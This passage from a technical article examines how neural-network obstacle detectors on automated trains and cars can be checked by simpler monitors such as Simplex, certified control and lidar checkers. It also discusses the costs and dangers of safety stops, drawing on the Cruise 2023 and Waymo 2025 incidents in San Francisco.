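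Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 measurements from simulator experiments with 43 qualified drivers. Cubes 90 or 180 centimetres wide appeared on or beside the track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The data include reaction times at 40, 100 and 160 km/h, but neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives the number of cubes missed, so a human miss rate can't yet be calculated from them. Drivers who are expecting cubes may also be more alert than drivers who rarely meet an obstacle.

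The driver comparison supports a target much less strict than 10⁻⁷ per hour, but not any particular number. It also uses an average over many drivers and conditions, so a detector that beat this average could still regularly miss a kind of obstacle that every driver would notice.

### AutomatedTrain

The most recent German trial, AutomatedTrain, avoids much of this difficulty by giving the train an easier task. It aimed to move empty trains between sidings and their first or last station without a driver. With about 42 million euros of government funding, the rail infrastructure company DB InfraGO and eight partners ran the project from July 2023 to September 2026. They presented their results that month at InnoTrans, the Berlin rail trade fair.

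According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from the German railway's digitalisation programme, the Siemens train ran in a protected environment at no more than 40 km/h, with a safety driver on board. It travelled from a siding to a platform at a test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. These conditions were narrower than two other accounts suggest. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* describes the project as proof that fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems, and Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) reports a first fully automated journey in such a system. Siemens also planned live demonstrations in Berlin-Spandau during the fair.

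At the low speed of 40 km/h, a train can stop in about 90 metres at the braking rate used above, a ninth of the distance it needs from 120 km/h. The detector can therefore have a much shorter range, and the networks in Cao and colleagues' study missed far fewer objects at that range.

A second train, from the Stuttgart suburban network, carried radar, lidar and cameras on ordinary lines. It wasn't authorised to run without a driver, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026), so a qualified driver drove it while the detector ran in shadow mode. In this mode, engineers can study the detector's decisions, but the detector can't brake the train. Shadow mode can reveal false alarms quickly because the track is nearly always clear, but misses take much longer to measure because real obstacles are rare.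 The handbook gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate for either train, so the trial doesn't yet show whether the 4 percent in the freight-train calculation is realistic.

Under current standards, the project also planned no safety-relevant function based on artificial intelligence or machine learning, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025). The system sounds the horn, applies the service brake or applies the emergency brake depending on which zone an object is in. It doesn't identify the object, so a cardboard box gets the same response as a person in the same zone.

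The system compares its sensor data with a digital map of the infrastructure to prevent false detections. A signal post that appears on the map needn't stop the train. The comparison has to be precise, however, because the system could otherwise ignore a person standing in front of a mapped post.

The project further simplified the task by leaving out level crossings and relying on ETCS to keep trains apart. The train cannot restart by itself after it has stopped for an object. It reports its position, the situation and its reaction to the control centre. A person there decides what happens next, because the project considers human judgement quicker and more reliable for this than current technology.

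## Checking a neural network with a simpler component

The six detectors on the freight train all do the same job, and any of them can stop the train. In another design, a complex component, usually a neural network, proposes an action or reports what it has found. A simpler component, which engineers can analyse line by line, then checks the result. If the check fails, a switch hands control to a fallback such as the brakes. The network can be as complicated as its task requires, because the safety argument depends on the simpler component, the switch and the fallback.

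Reactive fail-safety in EN 50129 works in much the same way: one item performs the function and a second checks it. But the checker of a vital coded processor only has to confirm that a computer ran its program correctly, whereas a checker for perception has to confirm that the answer is right, which requires evidence about the world outside the train.

Four conditions have to hold:

- The checker covers the hazard. If it only tests whether reported obstacles are real, it can't help when the network misses a person.
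- It shares no cause of error with the network. If both use the same camera, mud on the lens can defeat both.
- It acts in time, which for a train means while there is still room to brake.
- The fallback is safe from every state in which the switch can occur.

### Switching while the fallback can still work

The Simplex architecture addresses the last condition. Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simpler one stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. Its main flight controller is complex, and a secondary one using the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within that design's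 limits.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes two sets of states. An admissible state satisfies all the safety limits. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. A train travelling at 120 km/h, 300 metres from a fallen tree, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything. But it needs about 790 metres to stop, so the state isn't recoverable. Switching to the brakes is too late, even if they work perfectly.

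If the fallback is full braking, the recoverable states are easy to calculate. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the braking distance as *v*² ÷ (2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, and counts a state as recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than this. If slippery rails halve the freight train's deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, its braking distance from 40 km/h doubles to about 180 metres.

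The decision module has to switch before the train leaves the recoverable set, so designers commonly shrink the set by the most the state can change in one control cycle. Suppose the module decides ten times a second, and the train is travelling at 40 km/h and accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared. In one cycle the train gets 1.1 metres closer to the obstacle and its braking distance grows by 0.8 metres, so the margin is 1.9 metres. Each second of delay in the sensors and brakes adds another 11 metres.

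*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller run correctly in every cycle. If they share an operating system with the network, one crash can disable all three.

Jackson and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that the calculation relies on perception for the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the network misses the tree, the decision module calculates that there is plenty of room ahead and never switches to the simpler controller. Standard Simplex backs up the controller with a simpler one but leaves the interpretation of sensor data in the "trusted base", the parts that must work for the system to be safe.

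### Making the network supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of giving the checker its own simplified perception, because they wanted a checker with three properties that seemed incompatible. It should be verifiable, meaning small enough that its code can be proved correct, tolerant, so that it doesn't brake without good reason, and sensitive, so that it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions.

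In snow, a lidar records reflections from snowflakes as well as from solid objects. A simple checker that brakes only when more than a tenth of the reflections come from nearby would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams than that. With a much lower limit, it would brake for snow. Software that separates snowflakes from obstacles could avoid both errors, but it would probably be too complex to prove correct.

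In certified control, the main system does the filtering and then has to justify the result. It sends the checker a certificate, which contains the proposed action and a selection of lidar points as evidence that the way ahead is clear. A point beyond the stopping distance is physical evidence, because the beam must have travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker tests three things:

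- Distance: no point in the certificate is closer than the stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach both edges of the lane and the full height of the area to be checked.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

If the points pass, no object that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be standing in the checked area. For example, with gaps of at most 20 centimetres across and 30 centimetres up, a box 25 centimetres wide and 35 high would block at least one beam. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs these tests correctly, and used an automated solver to confirm the geometry for rows of up to 99 points.

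Finding good evidence can take a lot of software, but checking it takes little. The checker has 32 lines of code, while the system that prepares the certificates has 2,162, including libraries. If that system mistakes a branch for snow and deletes its points, it leaves a hole in the evidence and the density test fails. It can't fill the hole with invented points, because the design has the lidar sign its readings cryptographically. (The lidar experiments left the signatures out, though one scheme took only 1.4 milliseconds to sign and check 100 points.)

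The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the checker accepted certificates from which the filter had removed the confetti. They then altered the filter so that it also deleted plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the checker rejected the certificates. They report no error rates for either test.

The checker cannot detect a tall object that is narrower than the permitted gap, or some slanting ones. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. And because the beams fan out from a single point, a certificate covers a pyramid rather than the whole space in front of the vehicle. Suppose a lidar sits 2 metres above the rails, and the checked area is 90 metres ahead and starts 30 centimetres above them. Halfway there, the lowest beam is still 1.15 metres up, so a small child who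 runs onto the track at that point could be entirely below it. (An earlier certificate would have covered an object that was already there.)

Camera images give weaker evidence, since a pixel doesn't measure distance. Jackson and colleagues also wrote a certificate check for lane markings, which tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, it caught several wrong lane detections. It also rejected a frame in which one line was badly faded. In another test, the checker ordered a stop if it received no certificate for 0.8 seconds, so the car would stop if the camera system froze.

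### Railway signs and signals

KI-LOK, a German research project, applied certified control to trains in a shunting yard. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) looked at three signs that each show two half-discs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 permit movement. The three signs differ in shape only by the angle of the half-discs. A network that detects Sh1 where there is none could send a train onto an occupied track.

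The network draws a box round each sign it finds and names its type. The checker crops the image to that box and uses ordinary image processing to look for two separate outlines of similar size and angle. The outlines must lie within 18 degrees of the expected angle, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. Too few labelled railway images were available, so the researchers pasted altered pictures of the signs onto views from train cabs. This gave them 28,283 test images with 43,638 signs.

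| Network | False detections, unchecked | False detections, checked | Correct detections, unchecked | Correct detections, checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The checker removed almost every false detection, and each check took only about 0.7 milliseconds. But it rejected 10 to 15 percent of the correct detections, and it can't recover a sign the network missed. Even the best network missed 39 percent of the signs, and the checker raised that to 48 percent. Roßbach and Leuschel leave missed signs to other parts of the project. Since they made all the test images from a few pictures, the figures may not hold in a real yard.

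Whether a rejection is safe depends on the sign. Discarding a doubtful Sh1 withholds permission to move, as an interlocking would, but discarding a genuine Sh0 removes an order to stop.

In a follow-up study, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this by connecting a real network and the checker to a simulated train. They drew images from videos of the line to match the train's position. They also tried a second safeguard, a map of the signals. With the map, the train ignored any reported signal that was not on it, and stopped if the network failed to report one that was. They ran each combination 500 times.

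| Safeguards | Average distance travelled (arbitrary units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 6.4 | 100% |
| checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| map | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| map and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |
| map and checker, with stop signals exempt from checking | 247.0 | 80.4% |

Without safeguards, the train was safe in every run but useless, because it always stopped at the first false stop signal. The checker rejected all the false detections, so the train got much further, but more than a third of the runs became dangerous. The train was also less safe with the map and checker together than with the map alone.

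Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem through individual runs. The network would correctly detect a signal that permitted movement, which met the map's requirement. When the signal changed to stop, the network detected this correctly too, but the checker rejected the detection, so the train kept its old permission and passed the signal. Exempting stop signals from the check fixed the problem, but the result was not measurably better than using the map alone, since a difference of 2.4 percentage points over 500 runs could be due to chance.

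In a relay interlocking, a train's permission to proceed ends as soon as the proof supporting it is lost. The simulated train instead kept its permission until something cancelled it, so a rejected stop signal had the same effect as no signal. If the train had needed a fresh, accepted "proceed" to keep moving, the same rejection would have stopped it.

### Comparing networks and looking for unfamiliar objects

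Unlike signs, obstacles have no fixed design that a checker can test for, so *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of check for road vehicles.

One design uses several networks, each of which takes data from different sensors and produces a list of objects. A "function monitor" compares the lists only within a safe zone that changes with the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the networks disagree too much about an object's type, distance or size, the monitor excludes the one that differs from the majority. An "anomaly monitor" searches the camera image for anything unlike the training data. If it finds something, control passes to a fallback that uses no learned model. This fallback groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules for shape and size, such as a box for a vehicle and a cylinder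 for a pedestrian.

The researchers fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera network and a lidar network, and staged two scenes in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In the first, they mounted a poster of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck and the lidar network didn't classify it as any vehicle, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the anomaly monitor no longer flagged the posture.

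Aslam and colleagues call this evaluation qualitative and do not report the number of runs, the miss rate or the false-alarm rate. They tested each monitor separately, and both responded with an emergency stop, so the switch to lidar clustering is "not yet validated". The second scene shows only that the network learned a posture from examples it had just received.

With just two networks, there is no majority to settle a disagreement like the one over the poster, and if both miss a person, the function monitor finds no disagreement. The anomaly monitor might react, but only if the person looks unusual. It may not flag somebody in grey clothes standing on grey ballast at dusk, whom both networks could also miss. The fallback rules could also struggle with the scene that triggers them, because a person lying on the ground fits neither an upright cylinder nor a vehicle-sized box.

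The European project SAFEXPLAIN has applied a similar structure to trains. Its *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a case in which neural networks detect people and obstacles on the track and in the train's doorways, and estimate their positions. The research centre Ikerlan planned to simulate the algorithms' inputs and outputs instead of buying the equipment. This simulation can test how the architecture reacts to a wrong detection, but not how often a real camera would cause one.

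insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the project's general framework, with replaceable blocks for inference, supervision and diagnosis, and a safety pattern in which the AI influences a decision without determining it alone. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners also attached information about confidence to the networks' predictions. Confidence is a doubtful warning sign on its own, given that the small networks Gottschalk and colleagues tested made their most closely correlated errors when they were most confident. The project ended in September 2025, when one partner published a list of situations for the automotive, railway and aerospace cases as exida's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025).

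### Setting a threshold for unfamiliar images

An anomaly monitor raises an alarm when an image is too unfamiliar. One method that Aslam and colleagues name is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and tries to rebuild it. Engineers train the autoencoder on the same kind of images as the detector, so it learns to rebuild rails, ballast and masts well but should do worse with a sofa on the track. The image's score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, and the image counts as out-of-distribution if the score exceeds a threshold.

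Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar images that they kept out of training, for example so that only one in 100 of them scores above it. The following invented figures illustrate the drawbacks of this method. Suppose familiar images score 10 on average and unfamiliar ones 16, each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the monitor examines ten images a second.

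| Threshold | Familiar images that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Unfamiliar images missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.6 | 1 in 10 | 1 second | 4% |
| 14.7 | 1 in 100 | 10 seconds | 25% |
| 16.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 seconds | 54% |
| 19.5 | 1 in a million | 28 hours | 96% |

A monitor that detects three out of four unfamiliar images would also raise a false alarm every ten seconds here. Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than it does with random noise, because consecutive images are so alike.

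Overall accuracy hides this problem. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, also finds the usual accuracy measures insufficient for safety-critical uses. It proposes that researchers also report how serious different errors are and how long they take to detect.

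Distance makes the task harder. A person who fills 20 by 50 pixels takes up 0.1 percent of a one-megapixel image, so even if the autoencoder rebuilds the person very badly, the average score barely changes. Scoring small patches separately avoids this, but each patch adds another chance of a false alarm. An autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar object well enough to pass. Because it is itself a learned model, engineers can't work out in advance which unfamiliar objects will pass, and it doesn't meet the original aim of a checker simple enough to verify.

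### Can lidar prove that the track is clear?

A checker that uses geometry instead of learning shares no training data or labels with the network. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built one for cars in *Perception Simplex*, with the independent perception that Jackson and colleagues had rejected. Their checker looks for obstacles with lidar and compares what it finds with the network's list. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the checker applies the brakes.

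The lidar software processes one vertical column of beams at a time, starting with the lowest, whose reflection it treats as ground. It then calculates the slope from each reflection to the next. On a level road the slope stays near zero, while on the back of a car it rises to 90 degrees. A change of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle. The software doesn't identify the object, because the car has to avoid it whether it is a box or a person.

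Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could calculate the smallest obstacle it is certain to detect, which nobody can do for a neural network of the size used in perception. For a 64-beam lidar, the minimum height is below 50 centimetres at every distance up to the lidar's range of 75 metres. Neighbouring beams are 0.136 degrees apart horizontally, so an object 75 metres away must be about 18 centimetres wide to guarantee that it reflects at least one.

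The limits in turn set a safe speed. In a simulation with a coarser lidar and obstacles 75 centimetres high, Bansal and colleagues calculated a maximum of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. They then hid the obstacle from the network's output at various speeds and distances. Below that maximum, the outcomes matched those of a car that had braked from the start of each run. (The calculation allows 0.01 seconds for computing, although the slowest measured times add up to 0.048. Using those would lower the limit only to about 17.4 metres per second.)

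The formula implies that the checker needed a guaranteed range of only about 21 metres, because the simulated car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. With the same range, a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared could travel at only 20 km/h. With the full 75 metres of the better lidar, it could travel at no more than 37 km/h, slightly less than the top speed in the AutomatedTrain trial.

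Lidars with longer ranges exist. *SynRailObs* (2025) puts the range of lidar and radar on railways at up to hundreds of metres. But with the same 0.136 degrees between them, the beams are 57 centimetres apart at 240 metres and 1.9 metres apart at the 790 metres that the freight train needs to stop, which is wide enough for a person to stand between two of them. Someone lying between the rails can be hard to detect even at short range, since they may be only 25 centimetres high.

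The researchers also tested the checker on recordings from Waymo's cars. In 16 scenes, all in clear weather, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision, and the software automatically matched 7,402 of them. The team examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the software had detected those too. In 153 cases the label was too large or misplaced, and in ten the software had split one vehicle into two. This is a good result, but each vehicle is counted again in every frame where it appears, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests. The labelled objects were also mostly road users rather than the rocks and branches that are a concern on railways.

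The proof also does not cover the later steps that suppress false alarms. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, the checker is verifiable, and sensitive within its limits, but nobody has proved that it is tolerant. The assumption about the ground could also cause trouble. According to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), lidar methods for crossings assume that the ground is nearly flat. That is reasonable where a road surface lies level with the rails, but on open track the rails are steps in the ground.

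A more serious difference from railway practice is that this checker brakes only when it finds an obstacle. If thick fog absorbs the beams or the lidar stops working, it finds nothing and doesn't intervene. Bansal and colleagues leave detecting such conditions to other systems. The checker is therefore a second detector with known limits, and it can't prove that the way ahead is clear. It also releases the brakes as soon as the network reports the obstacle, whereas under EN 50129 the system would stay in its safe state.

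A lidar certificate does follow that principle, because missing reflections invalidate it. But it needs something beyond the stopping distance to reflect the beams. In the earlier example, the lidar is 2 metres up and the checked area is 90 metres ahead, so a beam that crosses this area at a height of 1.5 metres doesn't reach level ground until 360 metres. A beam that crosses it at the lidar's own height or above never does. On an open line, a train that required those reflections might never move. If the checker treated a missing reflection as a sign that the area was clear, the certificate would no longer prove that it was, since fog, a dark surface or a dead laser can also prevent a reflection.

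One compromise is to check only the lowest 60 centimetres. The beams then reach the ground within about 130 metres, and anyone standing on the track still blocks some of them. The check would miss overhanging branches, and ballast may return too little light at such a shallow angle.

Weather limits both designs. *SynRailObs* describes lidar and radar as relatively stable in different conditions and less affected by lighting, which is fair when they are compared with cameras at night. However, Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The rule probably exaggerates, because it assumes that only the air weakens the beam, while in clear weather most of the loss comes from the light spreading out. Trials on real trains don't settle how much weather limits these sensors. *D38.4* (2026), from Europe's Rail, reports that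 a passenger train completed 49 runs at GoA 4 on a Dutch main line, a total of about 392 kilometres, but mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather.

A fixed lidar beside a level crossing comes closest to positive proof. It always scans the same surface, so engineers know which reflections to expect, and a checker can withhold permission if any of them is missing or comes from too close. The level-crossing survey describes methods that compare each scan with a model of the empty crossing and update the model regularly as the surroundings change. The updates have to be slow or supervised; otherwise, a car stalled on the rails could become part of the model.

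## When stopping is unsafe or happens too often

Stopping a vehicle takes time and distance, delays other traffic, and sometimes leaves people in a more dangerous place. Yet nearly every fallback described so far ends with a stop, on the assumption that stopping is harmless.

### Stopping distance and waiting time

The table applies the braking-distance formula, *v*² ÷ (2*a*), to three vehicles and leaves out the time the brakes take to build up force.

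| Vehicle | Braking rate | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Distance covered in each second of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger train at 160 km/h | 1 m/s² | 44 s | about 990 m | 44 m |
| Freight train at 120 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | 48 s | about 790 m | 33 m |
| Car at 50 km/h | 7 m/s² | 2 s | about 14 m | 14 m |

The last column shows the drawback of a persistence time, the delay that filters out brief disagreements between sensors. Suppose the passenger train detects an obstacle exactly 990 metres ahead but waits one second for a second sensor to confirm it. The train would hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h, or at about 76 km/h if it waited five seconds.

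A car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects an obstacle 14 metres ahead and waits one second before braking hits it at full speed. A car on a city street usually can't wait for its sensors to agree, unlike a train whose detector has a few hundred metres of range to spare.

The train has less choice about where it stops. If it brakes now, it will stop nearly a kilometre further on, possibly in a tunnel or on a viaduct.

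### The price of caution

The freight train with six detection channels brakes if any one of them reports an obstacle. Suppose each channel gives a false positive in one of every 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, and the system makes a decision every ten seconds. The probability of at least one false positive in a decision is 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6 percent. With 360 decisions an hour, the train would make about two false stops an hour.

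For the train to make only one false stop in 1,000 hours, each channel could give a false positive only once in about 2.2 million decisions. Correlation between the channels reduces false stops, although it invalidated the calculation for missed obstacles. If all six channels always mistook the same shadows for obstacles, the train would make one false stop about every three hours instead of two every hour.

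Each stop also delays a train by more than the time it stands still. If the passenger train in the table accelerates at 0.3 metres per second squared afterwards, it loses about 96 seconds by slowing down and speeding up again. Two ten-minute stops therefore delay it by about 23 minutes, and any trains close behind have to stop too.

Measured rates of false braking are scarce. The best-known figures are for cars with driver assistance, and they count complaints instead of braking events. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking in Teslas, and estimated that 416,000 cars were affected. That is roughly one complaint for every 900 years of car ownership, but most drivers never file a complaint, and some who did reported several incidents in a single trip. Calculating a rate per hour or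 per kilometre would require recording every braking event and judging whether it was necessary.

### After the train has stopped

When a signal stays red because of a fault, the railway switches to degraded working. The driver calls the signaller, who checks what the remaining equipment shows and may then authorise the train to pass the signal. The driver proceeds slowly enough to stop short of anything on the line. If the interlocking can't confirm the position of the points, someone may have to walk out and secure them by hand. At 20 mph, the US limit for restricted speed, a train takes nearly four minutes to cover a two-kilometre section instead of 45 seconds.

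Under degraded working, the train can move again, but its protection now comes from a conversation between two people. On 9 February 2016, near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, a signal stayed red because another train was coming the other way on the single track. The dispatcher overrode it with a substitute signal meant for equipment faults, and the two trains collided head-on. Twelve people died. The interlocking had worked correctly, but the override that degraded working requires removed its protection.

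Passengers stuck on a stopped train may also get out without permission. On 2 March 2018, people on trains stranded for hours near Lewisham, in south London, opened the doors and climbed down to the track, which had an electrified rail.

False stops make the staff's task harder. At the rate calculated above, the freight train would make about 52 false stops in 24 hours and meet two real obstacles or degraded images, so staff would find nothing wrong at 26 out of every 27 stops. Fort Totten's controllers had learned to ignore their alarms after similar experience.

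If staff wrongly release the train in only one of 1,000 real cases, that error alone produces 8 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous releases per hour, more than 800 times the freight train's THR of 10⁻⁷. Restarting at low speed would prevent many of the resulting collisions, but only if a person or system can still detect the obstacle. A GoA 4 train has no driver to watch the track, and a person in a control centre may have only the images that the detector could not interpret reliably.

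### Places where a stop is itself dangerous

Train brakes are normally designed to fail safe by stopping the train when they lose pressure. In November 2000 a fire broke out on a funicular train at Kaprun, Austria, and burned through its hydraulic lines. The loss of pressure stopped the train inside a tunnel, and 155 people died.

Railways therefore try to get a burning train out of a tunnel before it stops. EU rules require passenger trains used in the longer tunnels to be able to run for 15 minutes at 80 km/h, or 20 kilometres, with a fire on board. A driver can also override a passenger's emergency brake until the train reaches a suitable place to stop. An obstacle detector that brakes the train on a single report could still stop it in the tunnel despite both measures. If the detector reports a possible obstacle while the train is on fire in a tunnel, neither braking nor continuing is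 clearly the restrictive output, so designers have to decide in advance whether the fire or the possible obstacle takes priority.

At level crossings, a safety stop also affects road users. A crossing that detects a fault normally closes to road traffic, which protects people as long as they obey the barriers, but after ten minutes without a train, some drivers will steer round them. A train stopped across the road can delay an ambulance. For an automated car, a crossing is one of the worst places for an emergency stop, because a train approaching at 160 km/h needs 990 metres to stop.

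A car that stops in a traffic lane relies on the drivers behind to notice it, because there is no interlocking to hold them at a red signal. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 69 metres to stop. On a bend, the driver may not see the stopped car from that far away.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight. When Airbus flight computers lose data they depend on, they can switch from their normal control rules to simpler ones with fewer automatic protections, and the pilots keep flying. This preserves control, but the aircraft handles differently just when the pilots have a fault to deal with.

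### Keeping part of the function

Automated cars have borrowed this idea of stepping down by degrees. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), at the time General Motors' robotaxi company, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. It lists five "degraded states":

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a minor part, with no effect on driving | works until the end of its shift |
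| 2 | part of a safety system, but the car can still drive and fall back | finishes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to base |
| 3 | something that puts its driving or fallback ability at risk | pulls over at the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | part of the main driving system, so a backup takes over | slows gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections |
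| 5 | the whole main driving system | stops quickly in its lane |

The car responds like a fail-safe train only in the last state. In the others, it uses its remaining abilities to reach a better place to stop. To do this, it must correctly diagnose what still works and have power, steering and sensors that survive the fault.

The car industry calls the stopped state at the end a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible. The standard that defines the term describes a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. A car can be in a minimal risk condition whether it has pulled over or is blocking a lane.

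In the design by Aslam and colleagues, staff at a remote control centre take over if excluding a faulty network or switching to rule-based perception doesn't resolve the problem. An operator who sees the car's camera and lidar data can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the car only when the operator confirms that the problem is over, much as signalling equipment stays in its safe state until someone takes it out of that state through a controlled procedure.

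### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After the car's sensors detected a collision, its software used the tracked object's position just before the impact to determine where the car had been hit. By then the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidars, which could detect only her raised leg, on the side towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. A frontal impact would have led to an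 emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the place as suitable. The perception error and the map error together caused the car to move instead of stopping there.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because its wheel sensors disagreed. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the car into a degraded state. Koopman, citing the investigation, writes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. He notes that Exponent called the stop immediate, although it took three seconds. At the braking rate in the table above, the car could have stopped from 7.7 mph in half a second.

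Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them. He suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way automatically. He proposes that, after a collision, a car should not move until it has unambiguously located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it.

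Exponent and Koopman also disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to, even by reacting to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a calculation in the same analysis that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as the woman entered the lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 4.8 metres to stop, which left 0.2 seconds to detect her and for the brakes to respond. It sent its first braking command after about half a second. At such a distance, sensors have hardly any time to confirm one another's readings.

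Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Krisher (2023) reports for the Associated Press that the updated software keeps them stationary in similar cases.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis caused trouble by staying stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and darkened its traffic signals. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

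According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Waymo's fleet at just over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas, so the figure probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

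Staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports at least one wait of 53 minutes.

Each request for confirmation was a sensible precaution on its own. A Waymo product director said at a hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, that the early hours of the outage had gone fairly smoothly and that the difficulties grew as it continued into the evening. In a hypothetical system, 20 remote employees who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute, so after half an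 hour 600 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

Stopped cars can also generate new requests by blocking others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, describes robotaxis obstructing other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. The cars therefore needed more remote assistance while their connection to it was less reliable.

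Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also removes some of the human checks and makes all the cars depend on the same outage information. If that information were wrong, many cars could cross too readily at the same time. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet, so outsiders can't calculate how large an event the system could now handle.

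### When a whole fleet stops

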